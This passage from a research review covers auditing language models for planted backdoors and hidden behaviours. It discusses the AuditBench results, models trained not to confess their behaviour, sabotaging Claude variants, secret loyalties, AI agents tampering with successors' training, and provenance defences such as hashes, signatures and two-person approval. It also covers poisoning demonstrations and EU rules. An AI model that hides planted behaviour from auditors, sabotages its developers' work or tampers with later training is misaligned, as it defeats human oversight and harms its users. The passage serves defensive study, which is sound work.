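Auditing success depended at least as much on how the behaviour was planted as on the tool. Across all tools, the average success rate was 51.3% for models trained on documents with SFT confession training, and 22.2% for models trained on demonstrations with KTO. For the second group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

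Two methods show the difference between documents and demonstrations particularly clearly. The demonstration figure for text completion can be calculated from that method's overall average because the four groups of models are the same size.

| Measure | Trained on documents | Trained on demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Confession rate before confession training | About 51% | About 9% |
| Success with scaffolded text completion | 82.6% to 86.6% | About 31% on average |
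| Success with SVD rank truncation | 85% to 98% | 18% to 38% |

SVD rank truncation comes from the May 2026 post. It starts with the same decomposition of the parameter change as the weight comparisons described earlier, and keeps only the strongest term:

ΔW ≈ σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ

The hope is that this term contains the planted behaviour and the weaker terms contain the training not to confess it, so that removing the weaker terms would leave a model that readily describes what it does. An investigator based on GPT-5 read the reduced model's answers to 15 general questions and made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. The method needs the original model, but the tools in *AuditBench* do not.

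The post proposes two reasons for the gap between the two kinds of model. First, documents describe the behaviour in words, so a model trained on them learns a description it can repeat, whereas demonstrations never state the rule behind the assistant's answers, so a model can follow the rule without being able to describe it. Second, the parameter changes from demonstrations were less concentrated in a single direction, which may make it harder to separate the behaviour from the confession training. A simpler reason also applies to text completion, where the tool prompts the model to write ordinary prose, which is the format of the documents.

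The amount of data may explain part of the gap, because the team used 40,000 documents but only 3,000 demonstrations of each behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues also point out that the benchmark doesn't equalise how strongly its models show their behaviours.

Even so, the result matters for fine-tuning, because SFT data consists largely of demonstrations. A customer who uploads harmful examples, or a publisher who adds them to a public dataset, would probably produce a model more like the benchmark's demonstration-trained models, which were the harder half to audit. The attacker may not even need to train the model not to confess, since those models confessed on only about 9% of prompts before such training. By contrast, the model in the 2025 game had learned about its reward models partly from documents, which may have made it easier to catch.

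The agent in these tests never saw the training data. Demonstrations that are hard to recover from a finished model may be easy to recognise in the dataset, and Egler and colleagues found that the dataset was the most useful evidence for the auditing agent they tested. A fine-tuning provider has the dataset, so the problem is smaller for it.

### Newer methods on the same models

The introspection adapter from Shenoy and colleagues, which makes a model describe its own behaviour, raised the agent's success rate to 59%. The next-best tool reached 53% and the best white-box tool 44%. These figures come from the benchmark's first version, so the 59% isn't directly comparable with the 58.0% that text completion reached after the KTO models were corrected.

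*WaXup* (2026) tries to make such adapters work on unfamiliar models. An ordinary adapter quickly memorised the 520 models used to train it. Adding merged models, made by averaging the parameters of existing ones, to the training set improved the adapter's descriptions of the Qwen3-14B versions of the benchmark's models. Results improved steadily as the share of merged models rose from 25% to 75%.

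*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a 2026 conference paper, adds a black-box alternative to SVD rank truncation. The method exaggerates the differences between the fine-tuned model's word probabilities and those of a reference model, which reveals words too unlikely to appear in normal answers. It performed about as well as SVD rank truncation, and it can also work without the original model by using a version with a safety prompt as the reference.

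The model from the 2025 game, or a replica of it, is a harder test because it has dozens of related behaviours. Keeping only the strongest term of the parameter change revealed none of its 52 biases, and keeping two or three terms revealed three. With the introspection adapter, the model described 16 of the biases, compared with two without it, but it never stated the objective behind them, which the human teams had to find.

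### How close these tests are to a real attack

An auditor in *AuditBench* knows that every model has a planted behaviour and gets ten chances to name it. The main test includes no clean models, so it can't measure false positives or penalise an agent that always reports something suspicious. The list of behaviours is also public, so an auditor that had read it could submit the same ten behaviours for every model and include the correct one about 71% of the time, which is better than any tool in the results table.

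*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller test at Anthropic that did include clean models. The team trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent tested all five, and a human auditor read the results and classified every model correctly within two hours.

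The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three sabotaging models. Individual conversations contained clear evidence against the other two, but they were hard to spot among thousands of others, many of which showed milder faults. The human found this evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations. However, none of the three models had been trained to hide its behaviour, and most auditors would expect a far smaller share of harmful models than three out of five.

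The choice of behaviours also affects how much the results apply to attacks. Researchers chose the 14 behaviours to cover a wide range, and some, such as flattery and self-promotion, appear so often that an auditor can find them just by talking to the model. An attacker would have reason to choose a behaviour that appears less often. Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that black-box audits were insufficient to detect narrowly planted loyalties. An attacker might also control far less of the data than the benchmark's team, which made half of each set of conversations demonstrate the behaviour.

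Some test models may not show their planted behaviour reliably enough to test auditors fairly. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* screened 13 of the Qwen3-14B versions and found that only seven clearly showed the behaviour by a standard set in advance. If an auditor finds nothing in one of the other six, that may be because of the model, not a failing of the auditor.

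Training can also damage a test model in ways that change audit results. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined two other collections of test models and found that many had become worse at ordinary conversation or reasoned in unnatural ways. In one collection, the logit lens revealed the planted behaviour more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76 across 19 models. Damage can therefore make a tool look less effective than it would on an undamaged model, although the traces left by narrow fine-tuning can have the opposite effect. The revised *AuditBench* checks three of its retrained models for such damage and reports that they kept about 95% of the original model's ability to follow instructions, but sometimes wandered off topic or invented facts about themselves.

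## Recording where training data came from and who may change it

Auditors can miss a planted behaviour in a finished model, so making it harder to plant one unnoticed also helps. In *AI Integrity*, a June proposal to the US government, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) set out how to do this. They want developers to be able to show that nobody has secretly changed a model, its training data or the systems that train and run it. They focus on the most advanced models, but a small company that fine-tunes a public model could use many of the same measures.

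### Threats, routes and attackers

Performance tests tend to reveal attacks that only make a model less capable. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about attacks that make a model serve the attacker.

| Form of attack | When the behaviour appears | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Political bias | Across many subjects | Least worrying, because repeated questions on sensitive topics reveal it |
| Backdoor | Only with a trigger | Already feasible, and able to stay hidden during tests |
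| Secret loyalty | Whenever the model sees a way to advance the attacker's interests | Most severe in the long term, though beyond the models of the time |

The proposal opens with a scenario in which Chinese intelligence poisons a coding agent so that it writes exploitable code for American users. In an earlier post, Banerjee doubts that such a backdoor would go unnoticed, because a trigger that covered all American code would probably go off during testing. A trigger that was one obscure phrase would be easier to hide but would affect only code that contained the phrase. Attackers who can already put text into a target's files can add the phrase themselves, so attacks on chosen targets seem more plausible than one that compromises a whole economy.

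Banerjee and Aarne expect most attackers to use training data. Anyone can put text on the public web, but they can't control whether it passes a developer's filters or whether its effect survives later training. Leading companies keep most of their SFT and RL data private, so an attacker would usually need an insider, who could also study the filters and write examples that pass them. Outsiders can still influence this data in a few ways, such as through public datasets and the ratings that users give to answers. They have much more opportunity when a developer relies on public datasets, as Amazon's Rufus-Air recipe does for SFT.

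The proposal treats direct changes to a model's parameters as a lower priority because setting parameters to zero or adding noise leaves obvious signs. That is true of crude damage, but a backdoor carefully written into the parameters can be much harder to find. Banerjee and Aarne are more concerned that someone could replace a finished model with a poisoned copy, which would bypass every check on the data.

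The proposal treats foreign states as the most likely attackers. It rates insiders and terrorist groups as moderately likely to try, although terrorists would be less likely to succeed. Among insiders, executives are a particular concern because they may have the authority to override security controls. The proposal also covers AI agents that might tamper with the training of their successors. It leaves out criminals on the grounds that other crimes pay better for less technical effort.

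### Hashes, signatures and approvals

Provenance is a record of where data came from and what has happened to it since. For a web page, the record would include its address and collection date. For text written by an AI model, Banerjee and Aarne want the record to name the model, because subliminal learning works best when a model trains on text from a close relative. The history of that model matters too. The security company Semgrep's article *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain Problem* (2026) compares the problem to Ken Thompson's 1984 example of a compiler that secretly adds a backdoor to every program it builds, including later versions of itself. Reading a program's source code would not reveal the backdoor, because the compiler added it.

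A record is useful only if people can detect changes to the files it describes. A hash function H turns a file D of any size into a short string, H(D). SHA-256, a common choice, always produces 256 bits, and changing one comma in the file typically changes about half of them. Anyone who has a trustworthy copy of the original hash can hash the file again and compare the two to see whether the file has changed.

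The hash doesn't show who made the file. A cryptographic signature does, using a secret key that only the publisher holds and a public key that anyone can have:

signature = Sign(secret key, H(D))

Verify(public key, H(D), signature) = valid or invalid

A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly this file, but not that its contents are safe. If a publisher plants ten poisoned examples in a dataset and then signs it, the signature will still be valid.

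Access control limits who can read or change a file. Two-person approval also requires a second authorised person to agree before a change takes effect, so a dishonest employee needs an accomplice or a careless colleague. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that more than one person approve changes to datasets and filters, and the release of a model.

### One dataset from publication to training

Suppose a university group publishes 10,000 worked maths solutions, and a company downloads them, converts them to its own format and fine-tunes a model on them. Someone could tamper with the data at any of these steps.

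| Tampering | What would expose it | When the check would fail |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider replaces the file on the download site | The publisher's signature doesn't match | The outsider has stolen the secret key |
| The publisher adds poisoned examples to a second version | A comparison with the first version shows which examples are new | The new examples look harmless |
| An employee alters the company's stored copy | A fresh hash differs from the recorded one | The employee can also change the record |
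| An employee adds examples during conversion | Repeating the logged conversion gives a different file | The log is incomplete, or the conversion gives different results each time |
| An employee deletes planted examples after training | Write-once storage still holds the version used | The training job read its data from somewhere else |
| Someone swaps the finished model | Its hash differs from that of the approved model | The swap came before approval |

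Training data could realistically be deleted after training. The forum post *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* gives this as one reason an investigator may have to work without the data.

None of these measures would expose poison that the publisher had put in the first version of a dataset, as in *Thought-Transfer* if the attacker publishes a new dataset under their own name. The records would still help once someone discovered the poison, because the company could use them to find every model it had trained on the data.

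Developers therefore still need to check the contents, and Banerjee and Aarne calculate how accurate a filter would have to be. They start from the 250 poisoned documents, or about 287,000 tokens, in the study by Souly and colleagues. If a filter removed 99.9% of the poison, the attacker would have to supply 1,000 times as much, or 287 million tokens, which is only 0.00029% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens. If the filter removed 99%, the attacker would need 28.7 million tokens. Banerjee and Aarne assume that the filter's success rate is fixed, but examples from one attack often resemble one another, so a real filter might catch nearly all of them or almost none.

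An attacker could also replace the filter with a weaker one. The developer can test for this by planting examples that a working filter should catch.

Training itself is harder to verify. The parameters change at every step, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne suggest making training exactly repeatable, so that an auditor could run it again, or saving the model's state at each step. They expect storage to be a problem. At two bytes per parameter, one copy of a 70-billion-parameter model takes 140 gigabytes. Copies from 10,000 steps would take 1.4 petabytes, though small adapters would need far less.

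A trustworthy copy of the training data would also make the finished model easier to audit. Banerjee suggests running the dataset through the trained model and watching for bad behaviour. If the poisoned examples contain the trigger, they should set off the backdoor, revealing both the backdoor and its trigger. This would take a lot of compute for general training data but much less for a fine-tuning dataset of a few thousand examples. The method wouldn't work for the biographical facts that gave GPT-4.1 a Hitler persona unless the questions in the dataset brought the persona out.

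### Who would carry out the plan

Developers would have to run most of these controls, along with filters, audits of finished models and monitoring after release. Banerjee and Aarne argue that companies won't invest enough by themselves and recommend four steps for the US government:

- Intelligence agencies would test whether they could break into AI companies' systems, while private specialists would try to poison models on separate test equipment. One or two companies would volunteer at first, and by the third year the tests could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts.
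- The standards agency NIST would write voluntary standards with three levels of protection. The lowest is meant to stop a team of about ten people with up to $1 million, and the highest an operation with 1,000 people and close to $1 billion.
- The Department of Homeland Security would set up a centre where developers and security agencies could share information about attacks, with legal protection for companies that do so.
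- Government research agencies would fund work on detecting subverted models, securing AI infrastructure and safely using models that might be compromised.

The proposal doesn't test these measures, and it acknowledges that many would slow developers down. There is also little evidence from elsewhere. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against AI agents and listed signing and provenance checks among the preventive measures. The sources linked particular safeguards to particular attacks 660 times, but only 278 of those links (42%) came with a direct test. These figures cover every kind of safeguard, so they don't show how well signing works.

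### What the rules require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their behaviour. Their security must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data or pre-trained components. The article doesn't prescribe signatures, provenance records or two-person approval, so a company would have some freedom in how it complied.

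This duty doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for many high-risk systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page, the article will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for uses such as employment, education and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A company that fine-tunes a public model to rank job applicants would probably have to comply from December 2027, but most general chatbots fall outside the high-risk category.

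*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, also examines Article 55, which covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Article 55 has applied since August 2025 and requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, but it doesn't mention data poisoning.

NIST's taxonomy of attacks, AI 100-2, by Vassilev and colleagues, gives developers a shared vocabulary for poisoning and the defences against it. It is guidance that NIST can't compel companies to follow.

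### Demonstrations and real incidents

In July 2026, the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear planted a flaw in an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. SecurityLab (2026), a Russian news site, reports that this took ten training examples, about an hour and less than $100. Paxton-Fear first taught the model a new coding style, which it kept using even when told to go back to the old one. After training on the ten examples, the model regularly wrote code that could let an attacker run commands remotely, even in response to unfamiliar requests.

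The low cost is believable, since *PoisonForge* also used ten poisoned examples per model. But SecurityLab gives no attack success rate, and a flaw that appears regularly is easier to find than one that needs a rare trigger. Paxton-Fear also said larger models were easier to alter, whereas *PoisonForge* found no clear effect of size. The experiment still weakens one argument in *AI Integrity*. If an attack costs less than $100, the technical effort may not deter criminals, at least from targeting people who download small models.

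Other demonstrations used narrower conditions. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes five backdoored open-weight models that inserted malicious code only when asked to change the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. In tests, they did so every time. SecurityLab also describes how David Kaplan of the company Origin built a model that secretly emailed data to an outsider while working on drug development. The researchers created these models themselves to show that such attacks were possible.

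Evidence of real attacks is much weaker. Banerjee and Aarne say attacks are already happening. They cite the case of Pliny the Liberator, a security researcher who reportedly placed text in public code repositories that later weakened DeepSeek R1's safeguards. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote, and the text entered the model through general training, not fine-tuning. Banerjee's earlier post describes a different case, in which xAI's Grok 4 learned to drop its safeguards because its training data contained many of Pliny's published prompts. He calls that case unintentional and says he knew of no evidence that Pliny had secretly poisoned repositories.

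A malicious dataset caused a serious incident at Hugging Face in July 2026. According to the company's explanation, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, the dataset exploited flaws in Hugging Face's processing software to run code on a server, and the attacker then stole credentials and reached internal systems. The harm came from opening the dataset, not from training a model on it. An anonymous account, Vechron's *I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset*, claims that a poisoned coding dataset stayed online for six months and was downloaded 2,400 times. Nobody seems to have verified the account, and it doesn't identify any model trained on the data.

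None of these accounts documents a deployed model harmed by deliberately planted fine-tuning data. Semgrep, where Paxton-Fear works, wrote in July 2026 that there was no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used open models. This is only modestly reassuring, because a successful backdoor would be hard to notice and a company that found one might not announce it.

### Whether to publish data methods

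Researchers who find a way to improve models through their training data must decide how much to release. Releasing more lets others repeat the work and look for side effects. Secrecy would also achieve little for a method as simple as BRIDGE, which a competent programmer could rebuild from the published description.

Withholding is easier to justify for material that would save an attacker real work, such as tested poisoned examples or the details of a company's filters. Banerjee and Aarne want the government to classify the results of its test attacks and share only anonymised lessons. They also want developers to keep their filters secret and divide knowledge of them between teams. They acknowledge that this could make the filters worse and concentrate power in the few people who understand the whole system. Outsiders also couldn't check a company's claims about its filters.

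A third option is to publish the detection method, as Microsoft did with its trigger scanner (*Detecting backdoored language models at scale*, 2026). This helps people who download models, but it also lets attackers test their work against the detector. A new detector can still expose old attacks, because attackers can't easily change copies of a model or dataset that others have already downloaded.

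A detector for the habits that a method like BRIDGE injects would be easy to build but would probably miss a different, harmful habit. It would be more useful to release both the original and edited solutions, each signed, with a record of every edit. Other researchers could then train on each version and compare the results, and anyone could check whether a later copy had extra changes. This would take very little effort, but it wouldn't protect anyone from a dishonest publisher.

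The one-sentence warning in the BRIDGE paper does much less. It shows that Cen and colleagues recognised the risk, and it may prompt someone to study it. But it doesn't specify which harmful habits a model might learn, how many examples that would take, or whether RL would strengthen or remove them, so a developer can't use it to decide what to check. A small experiment would have been more informative. Cen and colleagues could have injected a harmless stand-in for a bad habit, such as mentioning a made-up brand, at several rates and measured how often it appeared before and after RL. They already had the 2,000 training examples and the RL setup, and defenders would have learned far more from the results than attackers would.
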